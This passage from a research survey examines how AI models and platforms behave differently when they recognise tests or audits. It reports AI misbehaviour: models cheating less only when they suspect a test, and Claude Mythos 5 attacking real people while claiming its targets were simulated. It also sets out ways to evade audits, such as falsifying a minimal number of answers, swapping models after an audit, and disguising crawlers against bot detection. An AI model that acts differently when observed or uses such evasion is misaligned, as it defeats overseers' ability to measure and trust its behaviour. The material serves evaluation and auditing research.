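| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2's cheating fell by about four-fifths. Fable 5.1's result is harder to interpret, because a model would show no change either if it had already detected the test or if being tested didn't affect its behavior.

peralice tested only one task this way and calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts on most of the other tasks in the same collection, but it cheated when peralice tried it on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. The model may have avoided shortcuts in the collection partly because it recognised deliberate traps, though a single comparison can't establish that.

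Telling a model that someone is measuring its behaviour may make it believe it is being tested, but it may also simply remind the model to behave well. A useful control would be a sentence that urges good conduct without mentioning a test. If that reduced cheating just as much, awareness of being tested would not be needed to explain the result.

A researcher can tell a model that has behaved badly that it is in a test and see whether it improves. If the model has behaved well, as in AISI's sabotage study, the researcher needs to make it less suspicious that it is being tested, which is harder because assuring the model that the situation is real may itself sound like part of a test.

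In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the user. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising the tests.

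Researchers can also lower a model's suspicion by steering it, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations while it runs. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which steering changed safety-related behaviour, including experiments in system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. But Feng and colleagues' result makes it unclear how much of such a change comes from awareness. Heidari and colleagues steered three of their models towards the "test" side of the probe, which raised the average score for mentioning a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 3. However, the steering direction came from prompts about evaluators, so it may have led the models to talk about evaluation without changing their awareness of being tested.

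Some studies don't find a large effect, including *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026). The results need not conflict, because models can differ, as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 did when they responded so differently to the same sentence.

Developers have sometimes judged a test useless because the model seemed to recognize it, without knowing how much this changed the model's behavior. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for leaving most results of one set of tests out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used three extreme scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model clearly voiced suspicion that it was being tested in all three, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would act in real situations of that kind.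 Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another Anthropic model for a similar reason.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a measure that comes closer to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined transcripts of automated audits. A judge then decided whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

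The figure doesn't show what the choices were, or whether awareness made them better or worse. It also relies on a judge's reading of each transcript, with no comparison run in which the model lacked that awareness. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic says it aims for Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Anthropic achieved this, the results would be sound even if Claude recognised every test.

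### When a suspected test makes behaviour worse

Most of this research assumes that a model behaves better when it believes it is in a test. It may also behave worse, because actions in a simulation appear to harm no one.

In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. It used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code, XenoSpectrum reports. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

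Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, its answer was that attacking would harm real people. Its written belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have been more an excuse for attacking than the cause, and a tester who dismissed the attack as a mistake about the facts might be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence against a model even when its reasoning includes the claim that nobody real is involved.

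## How far can differential treatment bias an audit's result?

Differential treatment can hide most of a harm, erase a real difference between two groups or create a false one. The size of the error depends on what share of test users the system recognises and how much it changes their treatment as a result. Auditors rarely know either number. An operator that deliberately falsifies its answers may need to change only a few to bias the result.

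### The error for one group

Let *μ* be the rate of some outcome among real users, such as the share of harmful videos in their feeds. Suppose the system recognises a share *p* of the test users, and that recognition shifts the rate for those users by *d* on average. The other test users get the same treatment as real users. The audit then measures

(1 − *p*)*μ* + *p*(*μ* + *d*) = *μ* + *pd*,

so its error is *p* times *d*. If 8% of the items that real users see are harmful, recognised testers see 2%, and the system recognises 60% of the testers, then *d* is −6 percentage points and the error is −3.6 points. The audit reports 4.4%, little more than half the true rate.

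More test accounts would not correct this bias, because they reduce only random variation. They would narrow the margin of error around 4.4%, making the true figure of 8% look even less plausible.

An auditor who knows an upper limit on *p* can at least calculate an upper limit on the true rate. Recognised accounts cannot see less than 0% harmful items, so the true rate cannot exceed the measured rate divided by 1 − *p*. With a measured rate of 4.4%, the true rate is at most 4.9% if the system recognised no more than 10% of the accounts, and at most 11% if it recognised no more than 60%. If the system may have recognised all of them, the audit gives no upper limit on the true rate.

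An AI model that rarely mistakes a test for real use would come close to that extreme. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that misbehave only in situations that are rare in tests and common in use. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it confidently classifies a situation as real, and it does this in one test in 1,000. By Srivastava's calculation, a tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the misbehavior.

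### Comparisons between groups

An error cancels out of a comparison only if *p* times *d* is the same for both groups.

Suppose that 12% of what real teenagers see is harmful, compared with 6% for adults, and that any account the system recognises as synthetic gets a bland feed in which 2% is harmful. Recognition then lowers the harmful share by 10 percentage points for a teenager's account but by only 4 for an adult's. The table shows what an audit would report.

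| Accounts recognised | Teenagers | Adults | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 6.0% | 6.0 points |
| 50% of both groups | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.0 points |
| 70% of teenagers, 20% of adults | 5.0% | 5.2% | −0.2 points |
| 20% of teenagers, 50% of adults | 10.0% | 4.0% | 6.0 points |

When the system recognises half the accounts in each group, the measured gap halves, because those accounts get identical feeds. When it recognises mostly the teenagers' accounts, the measured gap disappears. In the last row, both measured rates happen to be off by the same 2 points, so the gap between them is still correct.

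Unequal recognition can also create a gap where none exists. If 6% of the items shown to real teenagers and to real adults were harmful, an audit with the recognition rates in the third row would report 3.2% for teenagers and 5.2% for adults. The platform would wrongly appear to be protecting teenagers.

Assigning profiles to accounts at random does not prevent this bias, because the profile itself may affect whether the system recognises the account as synthetic. A new account with a stated age of 13 that connects from a data centre may look more suspicious than an adult's account on the same connection. Location may have affected recognition in this way in Morosini and colleagues' experiment on X.

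### A limit set by what the system can observe

The formula *pd* holds only if the system never mistakes a real user for a test. In practice, filters also flag some real users, who then get the altered treatment too. If the filter flags a share *q* of real users, the error shrinks to (*p* − *q*)*d*. In the first example, a filter that also flagged 10% of real users would lower the public's rate from 8% to 7.4%, and the audit would be off by 3 points instead of 3.6.

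The difference *p* − *q* describes how well a filter separates test users from real ones. No filter can push it above a limit called the total variation distance, which depends on everything the system observes about each kind of user, such as their connections, devices, clicks and histories. If *P* is the distribution of those observations for test users and *Q* the distribution for real users, the distance is

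TV(*P*, *Q*) = the largest value of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all possible signs *A*,

where a sign can be any combination of observations. The distance is 0 if test users and real users look the same to the system, and 1 if their observations never overlap.

For any outcome measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages for test users and real users cannot differ by more than this distance, TV. The proof uses an equivalent definition that Srivastava gives, which lets us pair test users with real users so that the two look identical to the system in all but a fraction TV of the pairs. The system cannot tell apart users who look identical, so their outcomes are the same on average. In the remaining pairs, the outcomes differ by at most 1.

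This argument doesn't depend on bot filters or anyone's intentions, so the limit applies to a representativeness gap as well as to differential treatment, as long as the observations cover everything that affects the outcome, including any list the operator has of the auditor's accounts.

The same distance determines the highest accuracy a detector can reach. When a detector faces equal numbers of test users and real users, it is right about a share *p* of the test users and 1 − *q* of the real users, so its accuracy is (1 + *p* − *q*)/2. The largest possible value of *p* − *q* is TV, so the best detector has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2. If that accuracy were 60%, TV would be 0.2, and no rate in the audit could be off by more than 20 percentage points.

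An audit can miss a rare harm entirely even when a detector can barely tell test accounts from real ones. Suppose 8% of real users have accounts more than ten years old, a platform shows harmful content to all of them and nobody else, and every test account is new. The audit would find no harm. A detector that relied on account age would correctly identify the 8% with old accounts as real and label everyone else a test, so it would be right only 54% of the time on an equal mix of real and test accounts.

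An auditor might try to estimate the distance by building a detector. If the detector is 80% accurate, for instance, the distance is at least 0.6. The auditor learns much less from a detector that fails, because the formula concerns the best possible detector and a better one may exist. The operator also has data that the auditor lacks, including device details, links between accounts and the records of millions of real users. AISI found that most models did worse than chance at telling its simulated coding sessions from real ones, but this showed only that those models could not do it from those transcripts.

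Auditors also tend to run many accounts, and a group is easier to recognise than one account. Suppose each test account has a 10% chance of showing a sign that no real user shows. For a single account, the distance is 0.1, and the best detector is right 55% of the time. With twenty independent accounts, the chance that at least one shows such a sign is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the platform can link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card, it can then identify all twenty from that one account.

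This is the worst case for accounts that are independent of each other. Srivastava proves that the distance for *m* independent observations is at most 1 − (1 − TV)^*m*. But an auditor's accounts are rarely independent. Twenty accounts that join on the same afternoon and watch the same videos in the same order may each look ordinary, but as a group they look nothing like twenty strangers. Running fewer accounts reduces this risk but makes the results noisier.

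### Which findings survive

Sometimes an auditor knows the direction of the error but not its size. If recognition can only improve a test user's treatment, the measured rate of harm is either correct or too low. Apart from random variation, an audit that measures a rate of 4.4% then shows that the true rate is at least 4.4%, so its finding of harm is still valid. An audit that finds no harm is inconclusive, because the platform may be safe or may have recognised nearly every test account.

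This reasoning works for rates but not for gaps between groups. In the false-gap example, recognition reduced harm for every account it affected, yet the audit reported a nonexistent difference between teenagers and adults.

A platform may also show generic content to accounts it recognizes as synthetic, and then even a measured rate can be too high or too low. Suppose a platform shows suspected bots its most popular videos, of which 3% are harmful. If 1% of the videos shown to real users who watch gardening videos are harmful, an audit with gardening accounts would overstate the harm. Real users who watch videos about depression might see 20%, and an audit of that group would miss most of the harm.

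Blocking has a similar effect. If a lender's website blocks a suspected bot, the audit's script may record the block as a refused loan. If the site blocks one group's invented applicants more often, the audit will report discrimination that real applicants may never face. An auditor counting harmful advertisements would instead record a blocked page as harmless.

The likely cause of the different treatment therefore helps auditors judge how far to trust a result. As Datta and colleagues reasoned, deliberate deception is unlikely to explain a damaging finding, at least one about a rate. An automatic spam filter can bias a result in either direction, and so can a model's suspicion that it is being tested, as the attacks by Claude Mythos 5 showed.

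### How few answers an operator needs to change

An operator that can identify an auditor's queries can work out how many answers it must change to pass the audit, and change only that many.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum for an audit of demographic parity. This measure compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision, such as a loan. The number of answers the operator must change is at least

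(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group, rounded up.

An audit might send a lender 400 queries, 200 for each group, and permit a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. If the lender approves 122 applicants from one group (61%) and 100 from the other (50%), it fails by one point. Each changed answer moves a group's approval rate by half a point. To pass, the lender therefore needs to change only two refusals in the second group to approvals, which raises that group's rate to 51%.

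Unequal groups make this easier. If the smaller group had only 40 queries, changing one answer would move its rate by 2.5 points, which would be enough. Larger gaps require more changes, but these are still a small share of the total. For a model that predicts reoffending, Godinot and colleagues calculate that hiding half of a 16-point racial gap would take 39 changes in 1,389 answers. For a model that classifies hate speech, hiding half of a 0.8-point gap between language groups would take 7 changes in 18,225 answers.

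The auditor can include check queries to which it already knows the model's true answers. If the operator changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* check queries has a chance *c* of looking like any other query, the auditor catches at least one change with probability

1 − (1 − *cm*/*n*)^*k*.

With 50 check queries and *c* at 0.8, the auditor would catch the lender who changed two answers in 400 only 18% of the time. The chance of detection is 68% for the reoffending model and 1.5% for the hate-speech model. Godinot and colleagues propose improving these odds by hiding from the operator which answers the auditor will read.

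An operator may be able to hide much larger gaps from an auditor who knows the correct decisions but not the model's real ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* simulated operators that falsified as few answers as possible to look fair, and found that they could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. To catch them, the auditor compared the answers with its own labelled records and accused any operator that made more errors than a good model should.

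When the simulated audits grew from 100 queries to 5,000, the gap an operator could hide fell to zero in only one of four set-ups. The task in that set-up was to say whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling. Honest models make few errors on such an easy task, so false answers stand out. On harder tasks, an operator can pass off some false answers as ordinary mistakes.

### Audits that allow for a later change of model

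An operator can also answer every query truthfully and then replace its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new model must repeat the answers the old one gave, since the auditor could ask the same questions again, but that its other answers may change. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would be within a chosen margin of the true value for any new model the operator could adopt under this rule.

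Let *g*(*h*) be the gap between two groups under model *h*, and let *H* be the class of models the company might use. The auditor asks a set of questions *S* and reports an estimate *ĝ*. The audit is manipulation-proof to within *ε* if |*g*(*h*) − *ĝ*| ≤ *ε* for every model *h* in *H* that gives the answers the auditor recorded for *S*.

A random sample can give an accurate estimate and still fail this test. Suppose an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen applicants from a group of 200 and finds that the lender approves 50 of them. The group's approval rate is probably close to 50% at the time of the audit. The lender can then switch to a model that makes the same decisions for those 100 applicants but approves any number of the other 100, which could put the group's approval rate anywhere from 25% to 75%.

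To do better, the auditor needs to know what kind of model the company uses, so that some answers can be inferred from others. If a lender approves everyone above an income threshold, one approval at $30,000 and one refusal at $29,900 settle almost every other case. Yan and Zhang's best method keeps track of all the models that fit the answers so far. It chooses each question to minimise the number of further questions needed in the worst case. It stops when the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining models differ by no more than 2*ε*, and takes their midpoint as the estimate.

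No method that avoids random choices can guarantee the result with fewer questions. But choosing the questions is computationally intractable, even approximately, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Yan and Zhang therefore also designed a faster randomised method, which may need more questions. In tests with simple statistical models on data about reoffending and student performance, it left less room for later manipulation than random sampling did for every number of questions tested, from 20 to 120. The software handles only two groups, so *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) could not run it on a German credit dataset with four.

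The guarantee also depends on the company giving the auditor the same answers it gives customers. It would not have covered Uber's Greyball, because what the app showed officers did not constrain what it showed the public. It is harder to apply to a personalised feed. An auditor can ask a lender's model about the same applicant twice, but a changed answer proves nothing on TikTok, where even identical bots receive mostly different videos.

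*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proved that if a company's model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions gives a stronger guarantee than random sampling with the right number from each group. This is because the model's answer about one applicant doesn't help the auditor predict its answer about the next. The same limit applies when the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the company uses.

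For such a model, the range of gaps that the company could move to after the audit has a width of

2 − (share of the first group audited + share of the second group audited).

Before the auditor asks any questions, the gap can run from −1 to 1, so the width is 2. Asking about 10% of each group reduces the width only to 1.8. To reduce it to 0.1, the auditor would have to ask about 95% of everyone.

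Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate that a company with such a model could always widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*, even if the auditor chose the best possible people to ask about. Here *N* is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them, *B* is the number of questions and *s* is the size of the larger group. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000, and the audited model approves half of each. The company could widen the gap by refusing the 500 people it approved in one group and approving the 500 it refused in the other, so *N* is 1,000. After an audit of 400 people, it could still introduce a gap of 60 percentage points.

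These are worst cases, and real models can't fit every possible set of answers. Godinot and colleagues therefore measured the room for manipulation in four common types of model, from linear models to large collections of decision trees, on three datasets. They found that more flexible models left more room. On the two larger datasets, the versions that predicted best on new data left almost none, so a company that only wanted accurate predictions would be easy to audit. But a company that wanted to evade the audit could choose the version that was hardest to audit and, in most cases, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

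Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send queries. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that access to a company's code and training data would reveal changes made to a model by hand, but not that the company had trained many models and kept the one that suited it, because an auditor who repeated the training would get the same model.

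## What gives automated accounts away, and which disguises work?

Sites can detect an automated browser from its network connection, its technical details, traces of the software that controls it, or the way it types and moves. Platforms that require a login can also use the account's history. Most disguises cover only some of these signs, and a faked detail that contradicts a genuine one can make detection easier. In a large test in 2026, removing traces of the automation software prevented most of the refusals that a standard crawler met after a site's first page, but it did not increase the amount of tracking the crawler recorded. Faking the browser's identity and simulating mouse movements hardly reduced refusals.

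### Network origin

Commercial databases show whether a visitor's IP address belongs to a home internet provider or a data centre. A data-centre address suggests a bot, so some auditors use residential proxies, which route traffic through home connections.

An IP address alone is weak evidence of automation, though. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits to a test website from 20 services that promised realistic traffic. About 83% of the 507,080 requests came from networks on public blocklists, yet each of two commercial bot detectors missed roughly half of the purchased traffic. The researchers suspect that detectors avoid blocking whole networks because real people use those networks too.

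Obvious bots can also get through if their IP addresses have a good reputation. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built websites with common defences and visited them with 12 automated tools, including six AI agents, in which a language model operates a browser. A free bot filter from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of websites, let in simple scripts that openly identified themselves by name. The researchers attributed this to the good reputation of their university's IP addresses.

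The opening message of an encrypted connection gives another clue. It lists the encryption methods the visitor's software supports, and the list varies between programs. If a script claims to be Firefox but sends a list typical of a scraping tool, the website can tell the claim is false.

### Browser details and traces of automation

The browser fingerprints that websites use to tell devices apart can also expose a bot. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, reported 13 processor cores, an unusual number for a home computer.

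Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a visit came from a person or a tool, and which tool. It was right 60% of the time using the network address and provider, 45% using the encryption list and 93% using the browser fingerprint. With all three, it was right 99% of the time. A real website would probably do worse, because all the human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers, and the public's devices vary far more.

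The software that controls a browser leaves its own traces. Browsers set a property to "true" when a program controls them, and any page can read it. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the home pages of 10,000 popular websites with four versions of an automated browser. Of the sites they could analyse, 34% read this property, and 46% looked for at least one trace whose only use is to detect automation.

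Far fewer sites refused the visit. About 7% refused three of the versions, and 15% refused the fourth, which was Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) running without a visible window. In that mode, every request Chromium sends includes a label that identifies it. When the researchers removed the label, 75% of the sites that had refused only this version let it in.

Sites that check for bots but don't refuse them are the greater worry for an auditor. The property was "true" in all four versions, so many sites could have classified the visitor as a bot and still served the page. In the earlier notation, *r* may have been 1 on a third of these sites without any visible sign. Gundelach and colleagues did not measure whether the pages differed from those that people receive.

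Refusals also bias a study because they are not spread evenly. Sites served through Cloudflare refused at least one of the versions 37% of the time, compared with 26% for sites served through Akamai and 5% for those on Google's network. Readers of most crawling studies have no way to allow for this bias. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 such papers and found that 83% did not discuss blocking.

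### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI agents with 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields without pressing any keys. Those that typed averaged 10 milliseconds or less between keystrokes, while the students took much longer and varied more. The agents scrolled in jumps, and some clicked on a button without first moving the mouse towards it.

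A classifier that used only this behaviour scored above 0.999 on a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. One that used only browser fingerprints scored 0.82, mainly because three of the agents ran in ordinary browsers on the same computers and had identical fingerprints. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

The near-perfect score applies to the seven agents that Wang and colleagues used to train the classifier. Developers had built these agents to finish tasks, and most did little to imitate human typing. A sock puppet with more natural timing might be harder to detect. Behaviour also takes time to observe, so a website cannot use it to decide whether to serve a visitor's first page.

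### Account history

A platform with logins can also check an account's age, its past activity, whether it has a phone number and which other accounts it resembles. These are harder to fake than a screen size, because an auditor cannot create a history for a new account by changing a setting.

Krafft and colleagues set up 30 Facebook accounts by hand for their study of the German television station. Their software logged in to each account daily and scrolled through the feed as realistically as they could make it. From the fourth day, Facebook banned several accounts a day because the researchers could not supply phone numbers, and after ten days none were left. X's sign-up checks kept Morosini and colleagues from creating about a quarter of the accounts they had planned.

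The accounts may also have been detectable as a group, since they all followed the same regional station and nothing else. The bans don't show whether Facebook noticed this pattern. If it did, more natural scrolling would not have prevented them.

### How consistency checks catch partial disguises

A website can look for conflicts between clues that each look ordinary. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, which Mac users rarely use. Fayolle and colleagues found that another agent, Crawl4AI, gave an old browser version in its requests, while scripts on the page could read the real one.

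Venugopalan and colleagues developed a way to find such contradictions in bulk. Real devices come in a limited number of configurations. A phone model, for example, has one screen size. If visits labeled as that model show dozens of screen sizes, most of the labels must be false. The method counts the combinations for each pair of details and turns the implausible ones into rules. It also compares visits over time, since a device should not gain processor cores between visits.

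These rules cut the share of purchased traffic that evaded the two commercial detectors by 45% to 48%, but roughly a quarter of the traffic would still have got past each detector. The rules also flagged about 3% of real users, so an operator that applied them would treat some people as bots.

Contradictions help explain why "stealth" modes can backfire. Fayolle and colleagues tested two agents with and without such a mode, and a Google bot check accepted both ordinary versions but rejected both stealth versions. Crawl4AI's stealth mode had altered browser details so that they contradicted one another. BrowserUse's stealth mode had a different problem: it connected almost entirely from data centres, whereas the ordinary cloud version used home connections.

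The two agents that got past every defence, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, ran in ordinary copies of Chrome on a local computer, so they had less to fake. The researchers' classifier could still distinguish them from human visitors, so getting past a defence does not necessarily mean passing as human.

### Refusals after the first page

Sakib and colleagues tested several disguises separately on 2,000 popular websites between July and October 2026. Four conventional crawlers followed links by fixed rules. They ran Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a disguise, through the automation software Playwright or a modified version of it. An AI model controlled two more crawlers. One, SuperScraper, used screenshots to see the page and operated the mouse and keyboard through the operating system, with no automation software controlling the browser.

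Websites refused all the crawlers at similar rates on landing pages, between 5% and 8%, but the rates diverged later in the visit. On sites where the crawlers recorded at least six pages, websites refused the standard Chromium crawler on 0.2% of landing pages but on 10.4% of the next five pages. A study of home pages alone, like that of Gundelach and colleagues, would miss this.

| Crawler | Change in refusal rate after the landing page |
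|---|---|
| Standard Chromium | +10.1 points |
| Chromium with modified automation software | +1.8 points |
| Chromium with a faked browser fingerprint | +9.3 points |
| Chromium with link clicks and simulated mouse movement | +9.8 points |
| AI-driven: browser-use | −0.4 points |
| AI-driven: SuperScraper | −1.7 points |

The modified software, a version of Playwright that leaves fewer traces of automation, removed most of the increase by itself, so the AI crawlers' success does not seem to depend on a model choosing the links. Slower browsing doesn't explain the difference either. The disguised Chromium crawler, which combined the modified software with a faked fingerprint, requested pages faster than the standard one and still got fewer refusals.

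Simulated human behaviour made little difference for SuperScraper too. When the researchers turned it off, websites refused the crawler no more often on the same pages. This is compatible with the near-perfect classifier of Wang and colleagues, who measured what a website could learn from behaviour. Sakib and colleagues counted only refusals, so a website that used mouse movements to choose a visitor's recommendations would not show up in their figures.

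Residential proxies did not help either. With a proxy, refusals on matching pages rose by 0.7 percentage points for browser-use and 2.2 points for SuperScraper. The runs with proxies took place several weeks after those without, so websites may have changed in the meantime. Other customers may also have damaged the reputation of the proxy addresses. Websites seldom refused these crawlers even without a proxy, so refusals could not have fallen much. A proxy might help a crawler that websites refuse more often.

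### Getting in and seeing what people see

Sakib and colleagues also asked 26 people to browse some of the same websites with a browser extension that recorded what each page loaded. On the later pages that people and crawlers both visited, websites never refused the AI crawlers and refused people at most 0.4% of the time, but they refused the crawlers that used standard Playwright on 4% to 7% of pages.

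The AI crawlers found more of the tracking organisations that people encountered than the conventional crawlers did. But about half of what the AI crawlers recorded was absent from people's visits, compared with about a third for the conventional crawlers. On a score that counts both missed and extra organisations, all six crawlers did about equally well.

Much of the excess probably came from the AI crawlers' behaviour. They were told to dismiss anything that covered the page, often a cookie banner. In a separate run on 445 sites, browser-use clicked an explicit "accept" button 201 times and a "reject" button once. When a click clearly registered consent, scripts from an average of nine new outside domains loaded within ten seconds, compared with one after an ordinary click that loaded a page.

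The AI crawlers also stayed longer. Browser-use spent a median of 27 seconds on a page, compared with 7 for people. On pages that both loaded, its visits recorded 1.71 times as much tracking as human visits. Cutting its records to the length of the human visits lowered the ratio to 0.95. For SuperScraper, the same step lowered the ratio from 1.76 to 1.28. A disguise would not close this representativeness gap. An auditor who wants to know what people encounter has to match how long people stay and what they agree to.

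Changing the standard Chromium crawler's automation software cut refusals on later pages by 6.4 percentage points but barely changed the number of trackers the crawler recorded on matching pages.

One result does look like differential treatment. Sakib and colleagues ran two versions of SuperScraper on the same day and compared 875 pages that both visited. Scripts checked the browser's graphics hardware on 45% of the pages when Playwright launched the browser, but on only 1% when it started normally. Scripts from the same Google advertising addresses ran in both versions but checked the hardware only in the one launched by Playwright. These scripts probably inspect a browser more closely when it shows signs of automation, although the two versions also differed in whether they simulated human behaviour.

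People's browsers fell in between, with the question on 17–20% of pages. The version with fewer traces of automation therefore did not match them either. It missed a question that people commonly encounter, and nobody has explained why.

Sakib and colleagues pooled the data from only 26 human participants, did not record their choices on cookie banners, and tested only one AI model. The exact percentages could change with other people or another model, but the gap between getting into a site and seeing what people see there is too large to dismiss as an accident of the sample.

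### How auditors check a disguise

Auditors usually cannot see how a system has classified their test users, so they check the disguise instead. In *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022), 150 synthetic users searched Google for more than three months. Each had its own browser fingerprint and a home internet address in one of 25 American cities. The sites they visited and the terms they searched for marked a third of them as Democrats, a third as Republicans and a third as non-partisan.

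The researchers sent every user to BrowserLeaks, a site that shows what a browser reveals about itself. Each user's fingerprint was unique and matched the design. An independent service checked the users' locations at the start and end of each session and placed nearly all of them in the right city.

These checks confirm that the users looked as intended, but Google may have had other ways to recognise them. BrowserLeaks does not show how Google weighs a combination of details. The only comparison between users was a check that their fingerprints differed. All 150 users entered the same election searches each day and always clicked the first result, which could have marked them as a group.

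The search results offer better evidence. Google showed the users more of the sites they had visited before, even though none had logged in, so it was using their invented histories to some extent. Their politics, however, did not affect the political slant of the results. Matter and colleagues say this is because most of the partisan sites were too obscure to reach the first page. But the checks could not rule out that Google also gave less weight to the histories of suspected bots.

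In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) audited TikTok's app on a real Android phone. This avoids the traces of an automated web browser, though software still operated the app. Each account needed its own phone number or email address, and the researchers had to use it by hand for two to four days before TikTok enabled features such as liking. They stopped the manual use when TikTok began to show ads, which they took as a sign that it was treating the user as real.

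Receiving ads is weak evidence that a disguise works, because advertisers have long paid to reach bots that openly identify themselves. TikTok's response to likes is stronger evidence. An account that liked videos about pets received about three times as many of them as a control account that only scrolled, and one that liked sad videos about mental health received two to three times as many of those. The app evidently took the likes into account, which Mosnar and colleagues could not establish for TikTok's website.

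But Le and colleagues reported only one run for each subject and had no human accounts for comparison. TikTok also sometimes stopped showing videos, either because it had detected a bot or because the account had watched too much. An account that had passed the researchers' test could still be flagged as a possible bot later.

### Is it legal to disguise a test account?

Many platforms' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking those terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In 2016 a group that included Christian Sandvig, who had helped define the sock puppet audit, challenged the law in court. Two of the plaintiffs, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to test hiring websites for discrimination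 using invented jobseekers and employers.

The federal district court in Washington, D.C., decided the case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, on 27 March 2020. Judge John Bates held that merely violating a public website's terms of service, as the researchers planned to do, is not a crime under the Act. Because this meant they no longer faced prosecution, he dismissed the case as moot and did not rule on their claim that the law violated their right to free speech.

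The ruling gives auditors only limited protection. Other courts don't have to follow it, and it doesn't stop a platform from banning the accounts or suing for breach of contract. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but did not decide whether a written policy can limit authorised access or only a technical barrier can. Other laws may apply too. For sock puppets, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler were concerned about anti-fraud law.

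Krafft and colleagues propose that legislators make platforms accept bots run by accredited scientists. They argue that without such a rule, society cannot check systems that shape the news people see, because a platform can end an audit by banning the accounts. Under the proposal, the scientists could create accounts in large numbers but would have to ensure that their bots did not manipulate users, for example by pushing a subject into the trending list.

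The main objection to making platforms tolerate any account that behaves like a research bot is that spammers and fraudsters would copy the behaviour. They already run automated accounts that pretend to be people, and Venugopalan and colleagues bought their traffic from services that sell this kind of imitation.

Accreditation answers this objection if the exemption belongs to named researchers and they can prove which accounts are theirs. ChatGPT Agent already attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, which is hard to forge and lets a website identify the sender. But signing brings back the problem that Krafft and colleagues conceded. The platform would recognise every signed account, so those accounts alone could not show whether it treated them like human users.

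A regulator could instead keep the list of accounts secret and intervene only when the platform banned one. The platform would then learn which accounts belonged to auditors one at a time, starting with those it already suspected, and could use each one to look for others like it.

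## How can tests of AI models be made to resemble real use?

Tests come closest to real use when they reuse real conversations. A developer can take what people wrote to an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply, so there is no need to invent a user. In OpenAI's trials, a model took these conversations for tests about as rarely as it did conversations in real use. Scenarios that auditors invent are still easy to recognise as tests, although several methods make them more convincing. Tests that run over many messages also need someone to play the user. AI models usually do this, and they behave differently enough from people to change the results.

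### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation tests a new model on the openings of conversations that people have already had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's procedure:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, remove personal details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
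2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

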